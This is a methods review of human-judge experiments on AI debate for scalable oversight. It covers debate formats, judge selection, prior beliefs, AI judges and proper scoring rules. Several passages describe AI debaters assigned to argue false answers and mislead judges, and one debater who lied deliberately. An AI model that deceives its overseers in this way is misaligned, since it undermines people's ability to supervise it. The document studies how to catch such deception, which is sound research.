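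Releasing both debaters' speeches together prevents judges from identifying the dishonest debater by a slow reply. This doesn't work for a consultant, who has no opponent, but a fixed delay before every speech would hide response times in both conditions. Michael and colleagues also hid the debaters' identities until judges had given their feedback, because judges might otherwise have recognized a debater's habits.

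An answer's position matters more for AI judges than for people. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges could change their verdict when the two sides swapped places, so they showed the judge each debate in both orders. They told debaters not to mention their own name or the letter of their answer, so that the sides could be swapped without generating a new debate. Kenton and colleagues found that judging in both orders made no significant difference to average accuracy and concluded that randomizing the position was enough. They also point out that the correct answer always came first in Khan and colleagues' single-order tests, so a judge that favored the first position would have looked more accurate. Randomizing is also the practical choice with human judges, who would remember a debate if they saw it twice.

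### Length limits and verified quotes

Without a length limit, a debater might win by writing more. Khan and colleagues tested this by asking AI debaters for speeches of 100, 200 or 300 words, and the AI judge favored longer ones. They then asked for 100-word speeches and rejected any under 70 or over 150 words. Consultants could write twice as much as each debater.

The character limit shouldn't be so short that a debater can't explain the case. In the pilots by Michael and colleagues, debaters often left space unused under longer limits, but shorter ones made it hard to write a complete argument. Their compromise of 750 characters suited questions about stories. A technical question might need more space, so each new type of question needs its own pilot.

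When Khan and colleagues removed verified quotes and left only arguments, AI judges became less accurate because the dishonest side could lie more easily. Of 16 human judges surveyed, 81% said they based their decisions mostly on quotes. But the software that verifies quotes checks only whether the words match the source, so a debater can still quote a misleading passage or leave out the sentence that follows.

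Judges also have to notice which quotes are verified. Khan and colleagues changed the verification labels in finished debates and found that, with the original instructions, the AI judge trusted unverified quotes as much as verified ones. After they rewrote the instructions, labeling the dishonest side's quotes as unverified raised the judge's accuracy, and labeling the honest side's quotes as unverified lowered it. The same test would work with people, as long as the experimenters explain the altered labels afterward.

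### Questions from the judge and when to stop

Michael and colleagues first tried debates in which the judge stayed silent and the debaters decided together when to finish. Debaters couldn't tell whether they had answered an objection, so they sometimes repeated arguments about the same point. Judges had basic misunderstandings that nobody corrected. Honest debaters also agreed to stop too early because they overestimated how clear their case was to someone who hadn't read the story. Letting the judge comment after each round and decide when to stop addressed all these problems.

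Khan and colleagues found that judges were equally accurate whether or not they could ask questions, but questions may have added little because of how the debates were run. Every debate lasted three rounds, so honest debaters could not stop too early, and AI debaters received separate instructions for opening, criticizing and replying. Leaving questions out lets many judges read the same debate, so researchers can measure how much verdicts vary between judges. Questions are more useful in pilots, where they reveal what judges misunderstand.

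Judges who decide when to end a debate can stop too early. In the study by Michael and colleagues, some wrong verdicts came from judges who had stopped after one round. In another 8% of the debates that judges got wrong, they had stopped right after changing their mind, before either debater could respond to their new reasoning. The researchers suggest requiring another round in both cases.

A fixed number of rounds keeps judges from stopping too early, but it also means the debaters know that nobody can answer their last speech. Khan and colleagues chose three rounds so that each side could criticize its opponent and then defend itself. When they tested AI judges on debates of up to six rounds, GPT-3.5 became much less accurate after the second round, while GPT-4 Turbo stayed about the same. Of the human judges surveyed, 44% thought that more than three rounds would be useful, but Khan and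 colleagues did not test longer debates with human judges. A good compromise would be to require two rounds and then end the debate at random, with a maximum of perhaps five. Judges could not stop too soon, and debaters would know that almost any speech might be answered.

The rules must also specify what happens when the judge catches a debater in a lie. In the original 2018 proposal, that debater should lose. Michael and colleagues dropped this rule because honest debaters sometimes misread the story, and at least one lied deliberately because it seemed likely to help. Most judges still decided against a debater caught in an obvious lie. Leaving the decision to the judge is sensible while honest debaters make mistakes, but experimenters should record every exposed falsehood and who told it. If honest debaters rarely say anything false, a stricter rule is worth testing.

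Before recruiting judges, researchers should judge some debates themselves without knowing the answers. When Khan and colleagues did this, they quickly found debaters repeating quotes, ignoring objections and conceding. Average accuracy would not have revealed these problems, and the concessions would have raised it.

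## Choosing the judges and measuring what they believe beforehand

Different judges can reach different verdicts on the same debate. Studies with human judges have differed widely in whom they recruited and how many decisions each person made.

| Study | Judges | Decisions | Decisions per judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 19 people, mostly competitive debaters | 413 | about 22 |
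| Khan and colleagues (main test) | 21 trained judges | 953 | about 45 |
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 online workers | 896 | about 13 |
| Carro and colleagues | 507 online workers | 507 | 1 |

Competitive debaters can follow a long exchange and notice when someone dodges a question. But they are hard to find in large numbers, and in a small sample one unusually sharp or gullible judge can shift the result. A developer that used debate to train AI systems would probably select and train its judges too, so skilled judges are realistic for studying that use. They are a poor model of someone at home reading a debate about a vaccine. If Irving and Askell are right that debate helps capable judges and harms less capable ones, a success with debaters might not carry over to the public.

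Online workers are easy to recruit in large numbers and have the range of opinions that a study of prior beliefs needs. However, a fixed payment per task rewards them for hurrying. Giving each person only one debate to judge, as Carro and colleagues did, keeps judges from carrying over suspicions from earlier debates, but it also means every judge is a beginner.

An expert on the question being debated would already know the answer, so experts are useful as judges only outside their own specialty. A chemist judging a debate about physics knows how to weigh scientific evidence but probably not which side is right. Such judges may be the closest match to the people who would supervise AI systems doing research, but their time is expensive. Experimenters who can afford only a few could have them judge a sample of the debates that online workers judged. The difference in accuracy would show how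 much skill at weighing evidence in general matters.

### Training, feedback and attention checks

Judges need to know that one of the answers is correct, that the debaters may have been assigned their answers, and what a verified quote does and doesn't guarantee. A short quiz on these rules before the first session can catch misunderstandings that would otherwise look like failures of debate. One or two practice debates on questions outside the main set also help.

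If experimenters reveal the correct answer after each session, judges can learn which arguments misled them, but they can also learn the habits of particular debaters. A judge might notice that one AI model becomes vague whenever it defends a wrong answer, but the next model might not do this. In real use, nobody could tell the judge the answer. A sensible compromise is to give full feedback during practice and none during the main sessions, then test the trained judges on a debater they haven't met.

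Judges may not need long training. *Simple Logic Warnings Improve Climate Argumentation Across Prior Beliefs and Political Identities* reports that brief alerts about possible fallacies made people better at telling weak arguments about climate change from strong ones. Debate judges could receive similar alerts, but experimenters would have to give them in every condition to separate their effect from that of debate.

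An attention check given after a debate can bias the results, because the debate itself can affect who passes. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people and kept 507 responses. They dropped people who finished too quickly or who failed a question, asked after the debate or consultancy, about an uncontroversial detail of the topic. They sensibly chose the detail so that it would not favor either side. But if two opposing speakers confuse more people than one consultant does, the check will remove more confused people from the debate condition and make debate look better. Experimenters can put one check before they assign people to conditions, report exclusions for each condition, and repeat the analysis with everyone included.

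### Judges who ask a chatbot

An online worker can paste the question, or the whole debate, into a chatbot and copy its verdict. The experiment would then record the chatbot's judgment as the worker's. Carro and colleagues told participants not to consult chatbots, websites or books, but an instruction alone can't prevent this.

Judges' first answers provide a rough check on whether they copied from a chatbot. Before the debates, leading AI models chose the true statement on about 85% to 93% of the questions written by Carro and colleagues, while people averaged 48.5%. If a fifth of the participants had copied a chatbot that was right 85% of the time and the rest had guessed, the average would have been 57%. Widespread copying at that stage therefore seems unlikely. It is still possible, because the wrong statements were tempting and people answering honestly may have scored well below 50%,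 in which case copying could have raised the average to 48.5%.

This check can't detect judges who consulted a chatbot only after reading the debate. Experimenters can block copying and record when judges leave the page, but judges can get around both with a second device. A stronger test is to have some judges take part in person or on a video call. If the unobserved judges do better and their accuracy is closer to a chatbot's, some of them probably used one. Questions about a new, unpublished story are safer.

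### Why prior beliefs matter and how to ask about them

Judges who ignore the debate and keep their initial answers will count as successes if they started out right and failures if they started out wrong, but neither result is evidence about debate. Prior beliefs also affect how people read the arguments. In three studies with 3,000 participants, *Simple Logic Warnings Improve Climate Argumentation Across Prior Beliefs and Political Identities* found that people's judgments of climate arguments depended mainly on what they already believed, and less on their party or on whether the argument was logical. This was true when the arguments appeared in a neutral setting, but participants relied less on their prior beliefs when the arguments came with partisan attacks. Political cues can therefore change the effect that experimenters want to measure, so they should be the same in every condition.

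A study of prior beliefs should ask judges about both their general view of the topic and the exact question in the debate, because the general view can be a poor predictor of the specific one. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 were right about 64% of the claims before any argument, and skeptical judges were right about 61%. A person who trusts masks, for example, may reject the true claim that homemade masks work less well than surgical ones. In the study by Carro and colleagues, who wrote their false statements to fit a false general view, people's general and specific beliefs matched 67% of the time.

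The format and order of the questions can also influence the answers. A slider that starts at 50 or 70 suggests a number to the respondent. *Questionnaire*, the survey form for a US study of trust in climate scientists, avoids this by showing a scale from 0 to 100 with no marker until the respondent clicks. Carro and colleagues asked for the general belief first, so someone who had just said that supersonic aircraft don't exist may have picked the matching specific statement to seem consistent.

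Asking judges to record a belief can also make them reluctant to abandon it. Experimenters can instead ask about general beliefs in a separate survey before the experiment, as Rahman and colleagues did when they selected their judges. They can also skip the opening question for a random third of judges. If those judges' final answers are about as accurate as everyone else's, asking the question probably did little harm.

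Experimenters should ask judges which answer is true, not which side argued better, because a judge can admire a case without believing it. The two judgments are still related. In *This House Debates AI*, five people rated each of 100 debates between a language model and experienced human debaters, and their own views tended to move toward the side they had picked as the winner. Experimenters must also decide whether debaters may see the judge's beliefs. Michael and colleagues let debaters follow the judge's probabilities, which helps both sides address real doubts but also shows a dishonest debater what is working. Carro and colleagues hid the judges' prior beliefs from the debaters.

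### Judges with opposing views on COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues recruited judges through Prolific, an online platform for study participants, by surveying 650 US residents about the origin of COVID-19, vaccines and masks. After filtering for clear, consistent answers and a balance of backgrounds, they chose 34 people with mainstream views and 34 skeptics, who thought the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. The survey cost $1,973, or about $29 per selected judge, which is a modest price for knowing the judges' beliefs in advance. However, choosing only mainstream and skeptical judges leaves out people with mixed views.

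Each judge received up to 15 claims related to the survey questions. For each one, they first marked it true or false and gave their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read three rounds of argument from GPT-4o, wrote a comment or question after each round, and answered again with an explanation. A session took about 11 minutes, and the study collected 448 sessions each of debate and consultancy. The last two columns of the table give shares of all sessions, some of them calculated from the published figures.

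| Judges and condition | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | 8.6% | 15.5% |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% | 22.9% | 15.4% |
| Skeptical, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | 10.6% | 17.6% |
| Skeptical, consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 19.9% |
| All, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 9.6% | 16.5% |
| All, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% | 19.0% | 17.6% |

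Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream judges and skeptics. A lone consultant made mainstream judges less accurate and skeptics somewhat more accurate, so debate's advantage over consultancy was larger among mainstream judges (15.2 points, p < 0.01) than among skeptics (4.7 points, p = 0.2). This doesn't show that debate works better for people with mainstream views, because both groups gained about equally from it and the difference between the two advantages could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

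Mainstream judges were easier to mislead than skeptics. When they began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, they changed their minds in 46 of 76 sessions, compared with 25 of 64 for skeptics. A general distrust of advisers among skeptics doesn't fully explain the gap, because they accepted correction from an honest consultant almost as often as mainstream judges did (72% against 78%).

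Initial confidence only partly kept judges from abandoning a correct answer. Judges who began with a correct answer and confidence of at least 70 abandoned it in 27% of consultancies and 13% of debates. For those with confidence below 40, the figures were 41% and 12%.

All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. This selection, along with the practice the judges had already had, may account for part of debate's 10-point lead. Accuracy before the arguments was similar in both conditions, so the debate judges knew little more about the claims, but they may have been better at weighing evidence. Comparing the debates with only those 51 people's consultancies would remove the effect of selection, but separating out the effect of practice would require a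 new study that assigns the order at random.

In the first version of their paper, Rahman and colleagues tested climate claims only on AI judges. They added human judges for these claims in the final version, where they report that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across COVID-19 and climate claims. The lead on COVID-19 claims was 10 points, so the lead on climate claims was probably smaller.

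### Judges who see a single debate

Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which people have weaker opinions, such as quantum computers and images of black holes. Participants first chose between a true and a false statement about the general topic. The researchers called those who chose correctly "grounded" and the others "erroneous". They aimed for equal numbers of each and, when the groups were uneven, randomly deleted responses from the larger one. Participants then answered a specific question, read one debate or questioned one consultant, and answered it again.

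| Judges and condition | People | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, debate | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% | 4.3% | 12.8% |
| Erroneous, debate | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 4.4% | 28.9% |
| Grounded, consultancy | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% | 22.9% | 20.8% |
| Erroneous, consultancy | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% | 21.9% | 18.8% |
| All, debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4.3% | 20.7% |
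| All, consultancy | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% | 22.5% | 20.0% |

The gain from debate was largest among people who started with a false general belief, though more than half of them still chose the wrong answer afterward. Neither group's gain was statistically significant on its own. Balancing was only partly successful, because 60% of the consultancy judges were grounded. Among the erroneous judges, those in the debate condition scored much lower at the start (20.0% against 37.5%) and so had more room to improve, which makes the gains from debate and consultancy hard to compare. Average pay was £16.93 an hour for debate and £11.48 for consultancy, and this difference may have affected how carefully people read.

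Another group of 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different one about the same topic. After a debate about US policy on supersonic flight, for example, they had to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as people who answered the question they had read about. Carro and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions. The evidence is weak, because 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing, the true difference between the groups could be as large as 15 points, and nobody answered the second question before the debate. The debate could also reveal the second answer, since a judge who learns that supersonic airliners carried passengers can work out which kind of flight probably crashed.

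The answer key is another weak point, because no expert in the subjects checked it. The researchers took the true statements from specialized sources and wrote the false ones themselves. The key marks as true a general statement that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs". That depends on what counts as an organ, so a well-informed participant could have rejected the statement and ended up in the erroneous group. The questions also test unfamiliar facts and don't require long chains of reasoning, so they leave out much of what makes advanced AI systems hard to supervise.

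### Protecting right answers and correcting wrong ones

In both studies, debate differed from consultancy mainly in how often judges gave up a correct answer. In Carro and colleagues' *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate*, consultancy corrected about as many judges as debate did. Of the judges who began with the wrong answer, 35% switched to the right one after a debate and 41% after a consultancy. Of those who began with the right answer, 11% gave it up after a debate and 44% after a consultancy. Among the mainstream judges in Rahman and colleagues' study, the two conditions corrected 43% and 42% of wrong answers.

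An honest consultant can be very convincing when nobody contradicts it. Mainstream judges corrected 35 wrong answers in consultancy, 31 of them in sessions with an honest consultant. In a debate, every judge hears a case for the true answer and a case against it, and these effects roughly cancel out for judges who start out wrong. Judges who start out right benefit because somebody defends their answer.

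The mix of prior beliefs can therefore change the result of an experiment even if debate and consultancy work exactly as before. Let *P* be the share of judges who start with the right answer, *k* the share of those who keep it, and *c* the share of the others who switch to it. Final accuracy is

*Pk* + (1 − *P*)*c*.

With the rates from Carro and colleagues, *k* is 0.89 and *c* is 0.35 for debate, while *k* is 0.56 and *c* is 0.41 for consultancy. If 30% of judges start out right, debate finishes about 6 points ahead. Its lead grows to 14 points if half start out right and to 22 points if 70% do. These rates come from small numbers of people (only four judges gave up a correct answer in the debates), so the exact leads are uncertain. If a study reports *P*, *k* and *c* for each condition, readers can work out what would happen with judges who hold different beliefs. For the hardest questions,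 where most people start with the same wrong idea, *c* matters most, and neither study shows an advantage for debate on that measure.

### Groups of judges

Several judges might catch mistakes that one would miss. Carro and colleagues tested this by having small groups of judges discuss a debate in an online chat for 3 to 10 minutes, with a researcher as neutral coordinator. The discussion didn't improve accuracy, which rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after judges read the debate and was 62.2% after they discussed it. In another version, one person discussed the debate with two language models that each had to defend one of the answers. Accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

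Voting looked better. The researchers formed 72 groups of three from people who had already judged debates on the same question, and took the majority's answer as the group's. Group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it (p = .028). With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = .028). After the debate, the two methods differed by only two groups out of 72, so there is little reason to prefer the weighted vote.

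Part of this larger gain comes from the arithmetic of voting. If three people judge independently and each is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. This is 35% when *p* is 40%, and 65% when *p* is 60%. Voting therefore turns a 20-point improvement by individuals into a 30-point improvement by groups, and the extra 10 points don't require anyone to judge better. Voting lowers accuracy when each person is more likely to be wrong than right. Groups in which most members had started with a false general belief were right only 41.7% of the time after the debate. An experiment that uses voting should also report individual accuracy, and compare the benefit of voting with what the same number of judges could achieve by each judging a separate debate.

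Shared mistakes were an even bigger problem for panels of language models. Carro and colleagues found that panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were no more accurate than panels of three. Forcing three copies to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = .022), because a model in the minority often switched to the majority's answer whether or not its own was right. Discussion helped only when seven judges came from a mix of models, raising accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = .006). Those judges also played people with different backgrounds, so we can't tell whether the mix of models or the mix of roles caused the gain.

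### When language models can stand in for people

AI judges cost little and don't need breaks, so they would be convenient substitutes for people if they responded to debates in the same way. The results of Rahman and colleagues look promising at first. GPT-4o was 69.8% accurate after a debate, almost the same as people (70.1%), and every type of AI judge they tried was more accurate after debate than after consultancy. When they gave GPT-4o the background and COVID-19 beliefs of a real participant, its accuracy rose to 77.3%, and to 78.5% if the debaters knew those beliefs.

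Judges with similar average accuracy can still disagree about individual debates, however. GPT-4o without an assigned identity gave the same verdict as the human judge in 67.9% of debates. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, would agree 58% of the time, so the model predicted individual verdicts only modestly better than its average accuracy would suggest. Giving it a participant's identity made it more accurate but did not raise its agreement with that person in debates, which was 66.1%. In consultancy, the assigned identity raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%. A fair standard for the model would be how often two people with similar beliefs agree about the same debate, but measuring that would require several human judges per debate.

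In the study by Carro and colleagues, AI judges did not show the overall pattern. When the researchers assigned no beliefs, debate significantly improved the accuracy of GPT-5.2 (from 84.9% to 90.4%) but not of the other leading models, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (p = .068). The small open model Gemma-3-4B dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers also instructed models to hold a false general belief, like the human judges who held one. Those people went from 20.0% to 44.4% correct after a debate. Among the models given this instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%, but GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6% and Claude Sonnet 4 from 13.1% to 8.1%.

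Carro and colleagues offer several reasons for the difference:

- The models probably knew most of the facts from their training, so a debate had little to teach them. People were missing the information that the debaters supplied.
- A model told to hold a false belief isn't mistaken in the way a person is. Its instructions were to answer from the assigned point of view and also to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough. A stubborn answer may only show which instruction it followed.
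- Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too similar in ability to the debater, Claude Opus 4.5, to gain much from it, while the small open models may have been too weak to evaluate the arguments.
- Judging debates may be unfamiliar to these models, as Kenton and colleagues had also suspected.

The first two reasons are the most convincing because they also help explain why models did well in earlier experiments with hidden stories, where the AI judge lacked a fact and had no assigned belief to defend. These reasons suggest why assigned beliefs had such different effects in the two studies. A model can still use what it knows when the instruction is weak, but mostly acts out the belief when the instruction is strong. Carro and colleagues also suggest that the strength of the induced belief may explain the difference. But when they compared weaker and stronger ways of inducing beliefs in small open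 models, debate lowered accuracy by a similar amount with each (8 to 11 points on average). This doesn't settle the question for larger models such as GPT-4o.

AI judges are therefore best suited to preliminary work, such as finding debates in which a debater concedes or comparing drafts of the instructions. They can replace some human judges in a main experiment if they don't already know the answers and if debate changes their verdicts in the same way it changes people's. Experimenters can test this by having people and models judge the same 100 or so debates and comparing *k* and *c* as well as final accuracy. They need to repeat the test whenever they change the judge model or the type of question. The existing evidence gives no good reason to trust a model that has been told what to believe as a substitute for people when studying how their own beliefs affect their verdicts.

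## Rewarding judges and measuring their confidence

Accuracy scores treat a judge who ends a debate 51% sure of the right answer the same as one who ends it 99% sure. The difference matters for supervising AI systems, because a developer could discard hesitant verdicts and train only on confident ones. Michael and colleagues hoped that a debate too complicated for the judge would leave the judge undecided instead of confidently wrong. This helps only if judges are right more often when they say they are more confident. Experimenters therefore have to ask judges for probabilities, give them a reason to report those probabilities honestly, and check them against the correct answers.

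### Scores that reward honesty

Giving judges points in proportion to the probability they put on the correct answer encourages them to exaggerate their confidence. Let *b* be the judge's real belief that answer A is correct and *r* the probability they report. Their expected points are *br* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *r*), which rise with *r* whenever *b* is above one half, so a judge who is 60% sure of A does best by reporting 100%.

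A proper scoring rule removes this temptation. Two are in common use, and in both *p* is the probability that the judge gave to the answer that turned out to be correct:

- The logarithmic score is log₂(*p*). It is 0 for a judge who was certain and right and −1 for one who said 50%, and it falls without limit as *p* approaches zero.
- The quadratic or Brier score is a penalty of (1 − *p*)². It is 0 for a judge who was certain and right, 0.25 for one who said 50%, and 1 for one who was certain and wrong.

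With the quadratic rule, the judge's expected penalty is

*b*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *b*)*r*² = (*r* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*).

The judge controls only *r*, so the penalty is smallest when *r* equals *b*. With the logarithmic rule, the expected score is *b* log₂(*r*) + (1 − *b*) log₂(1 − *r*). Its slope is proportional to *b*/*r* − (1 − *b*)/(1 − *r*), which is positive when *r* is below *b* and negative when *r* is above it. The expected score is therefore again highest when the judge reports honestly, with *r* equal to *b*.

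The rules treat confident mistakes differently. If a judge is wrong, raising their confidence from 90% to 99% increases the quadratic penalty only from 0.81 to 0.98, but it lowers the logarithmic score from −3.3 to −6.6. After one mistake at 99%, a judge would need almost six near-certain correct verdicts to catch up with someone who always says 50%. This heavier penalty suits research on oversight, where confident mistakes do the most damage, but it also lets a few sessions dominate an average. Experimenters who use the logarithmic rule should limit reports to between 1% and 99%, because a judge who gives the correct answer a probability of zero scores minus infinity.

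### A charge for every extra round

Michael and colleagues gave each judge a score of

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Without the charge, a judge could keep asking for quotations until the debaters had revealed the whole story, and the knowledge gap would disappear. The charge makes accuracy a measure of what debate can do for someone with limited time.

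A judge who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1. A well-calibrated judge who is 90% sure has an expected score of 0.9 × log₂(0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1), or about −0.47. At 92%, the expected score rises to about −0.40, a gain that exceeds the 0.05 penalty for one more round. The researchers set the penalty on this basis, expecting judges to continue until they were very confident or saw nothing more to gain.

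The calculation overstates the value of another round. A judge who is honestly 90% sure can't expect to become surer on average, because if they could predict a rise, they should already be surer. Suppose another round would leave the judge at 92% four times out of five and at 82% otherwise. The average is still 90%, and the expected score improves by only 0.01, so the judge should stop. If the round would instead take them to 98% about four times out of five and to 60% otherwise, the expected gain is 0.15, and they should continue. The charge therefore discourages rounds that seem likely to change little, but a judge who has read only the opening statements may not foresee how much a rebuttal could change.

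The researchers suggest that judges still often stopped too early because another round took time and effort, which the score didn't account for. They paid judges by the hour regardless of score and ranked them on a leaderboard by their average, so the only reward for a good score was standing among colleagues. Rankings also give a judge who is slightly behind and wants first place a reason to overstate their confidence and hope to be lucky. A pilot could randomly assign charges of 0, 0.02 and 0.05 to measure how much the charge itself shortens sessions.

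Debaters also had a leaderboard, which scored them by the logarithm of the judge's final probability for their answer. There was no penalty for length, since a debater who expected to lose might otherwise have tried to lose quickly. Increasing the probability from 1% to 2% raised the score as much as increasing it from 50% to 100%, so a losing debater had good reason to keep arguing.

Only the judge's final probabilities counted toward the score, but the debaters could also see the probabilities the judge reported along the way. A judge could pretend to be less sure to get more evidence out of them, so Michael and colleagues are not quite right to argue that judges had no reason to misreport their beliefs during the debate. Experimenters who want to study how beliefs change during a debate should collect a private probability after each round.

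The average scores show how much misplaced confidence lowered judges' scores. In this table, the third column adds back the largest charge that the average number of rounds could have produced. The last column shows what judges would have scored, before any charge, if they had always stated their average accuracy as their confidence.

| Condition | Average score | Without the charge, at best | Constant, accurate confidence |
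|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | −0.89 | −0.76 | −0.63 |
| Human consultancy | −1.24 | −1.04 | −0.83 |
| GPT-4 debate | −1.20 | −1.01 | −0.76 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | −1.16 | −0.95 | −0.72 |

Judges could score −1 by saying 50% and leaving, and only human debate led to a higher score. Michael and colleagues attribute the other three results to the penalty, but it accounts for at most 0.21 points. Judges in human consultancy reached the correct verdict 74% of the time, but they would have scored below −1 even without the penalty because they were too confident in their wrong verdicts.

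### Do people understand the incentives?

Liu and colleagues used a much simpler reward in their study of detective stories. They paid participants $4.50 for taking part and $0.50 more for identifying the real culprit. A flat bonus is easy to understand and gives judges a reason to pick the answer they think more likely. But it pays the same for a lucky guess as for a well-reasoned answer, and it doesn't reward judges for reporting their confidence honestly on the study's seven-point scale. It also gives them little incentive to read carefully, since effort that raises their chance of being right from 60% to 80% earns them an average of 10 cents more.

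When the reward is money, proper scoring rules encourage honest reports from people who maximize their average payment, but a cautious person may prefer a safer payment and move their report toward 50%. Hossain and Okui's *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013) addresses this by using the score to set the chance of winning a fixed prize. Someone who wants the best chance of winning should then report honestly, whatever their attitude to risk.

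Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people respond to that rule as the theory predicts. The experimenters chose a red or a blue urn at random, told students the probability that it was red, and asked them to state that probability, so the experimenters knew what an honest answer was. A student who reported a probability *q* for red won $8 with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the urn was red, and 1 − *q*² if it was blue.

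| Report when the true probability is 80% | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |

Reporting 70% instead of 80% looks attractive because it lowers the chance of winning by 5 percentage points if the judge is right but raises it by 15 if the judge is wrong. For a judge who is 80% confident, it lowers the overall chance of winning by only one percentage point, which is worth 8 cents.

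Students who saw these numbers gave many more false reports than students who didn't, and their errors leaned toward 50%, while the other students' errors had no systematic lean. When students learned about the payoffs gradually, through feedback after each round, they began with few false reports and ended with as many as those who had seen the numbers from the start. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning removed the lean toward 50%, but false reports remained common. In *Belief Elicitation* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, error rates exceeded 40% when the incentives were transparent, and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth.

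These errors can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition. When participants didn't see the payoff numbers, men were more overconfident than women, which helped explain why more men chose to compete, as in the original experiment. The measured gap in confidence disappeared when participants saw the numbers. A debate study could miss a real difference between conditions in the same way, especially if judges are more confident in one condition, because their reported confidence then has further to move toward 50%.

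*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the bias by reanalyzing the original data, without testing new people. A later review by the same three researchers, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024), concludes that the most popular ways of rewarding stated beliefs discourage honest reports in practice. Most debate judges now work online, and *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, compared two theoretically sound payment methods with simply asking people in that setting. The payment methods took significantly more mental effort. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary of that study, adds that they don't always produce better data.

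Rewards can still be useful. Danz and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which proper rules produced better reports than improper ones or no incentive. Their own task was also unusual, because participants knew the correct probability and only had to repeat it, whereas a debate judge has to work one out. The practical lesson is to use a proper rule but explain its arithmetic only to judges who ask. Experimenters can tell everyone else that honest reports earn the most on average. Michael and colleagues showed their judges a bar chart of the score they would receive if either answer proved correct. Danz and colleagues give reason to doubt this kind of display, although the chart showed a different rule and no money was at stake.

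Experimenters can check whether a group of judges understands the task by asking a few questions with known probabilities. If a bag holds eight red balls and two blue ones, a judge who says the chance of drawing red is 70% is probably responding to the payment or misunderstanding the scale. That judge's stated confidence in a debate will be hard to interpret.

### Calibration and its limits

A judge is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the verdicts they give with 80% confidence are correct. The usual summary is expected calibration error. The experimenter sorts verdicts into groups by confidence, often in steps of ten points, and compares the average confidence in each group with the share of correct verdicts. If group *k* contains *n*ₖ of the *N* verdicts, with average confidence *c*ₖ and accuracy *a*ₖ, then

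expected calibration error = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) |*a*ₖ − *c*ₖ|.

A judge can get a perfect calibration error of zero without having learned anything. For example, a judge who says 50% every time and picks an answer at random will be right half the time, which matches the stated confidence. This happened to some extent in the study by Michael and colleagues. When they used the probabilities from every round, GPT-4's debates had the lowest calibration error of the four conditions, apparently because judges often stayed between 50% and 60%, where their confidence was more accurate than elsewhere on the scale.

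The Brier score avoids this problem because it also rewards judges for telling true answers from false ones. To see how, take the probability that judges give to one fixed answer, such as the one listed first. Let *f*ₖ be the probability stated in group *k*, *s*ₖ the share of that group's sessions in which the first answer was correct, and *s* the share in all sessions. If everyone in a group states the same probability, the average Brier score is

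Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*f*ₖ − *s*ₖ)² − Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*s*ₖ − *s*)² + *s*(1 − *s*).

The squared gaps between *f*ₖ and *s*ₖ measure miscalibration. The sum after the minus sign, called resolution, is large when the judge's probabilities separate the sessions in which the first answer is correct from those in which it isn't. The remaining term depends only on the questions, and equals 0.25 when the first answer is correct half the time. A judge who always says 50% then has no miscalibration or resolution and scores 0.25.

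| Invented judge | Accuracy | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −1.00 |
| Always 80% sure, right 80% of the time | 80% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | −0.72 |
| Always 99% sure, right 80% of the time | 80% | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.20 | −1.34 |
| Half the time 95% sure, half the time 65% sure, and right as often as stated | 80% | 0 | 0.11 | 0.14 | −0.61 |

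The last three judges have the same accuracy. The one who varies their confidence is the most useful, because a supervisor knows which of their verdicts to trust. But neither accuracy nor calibration error distinguishes this judge from the one who is always 80% sure. Of the two proper scores, the Brier score ranks a judge who is always 99% sure ahead of one who always says 50%, while the logarithmic score ranks the first judge well behind the second.

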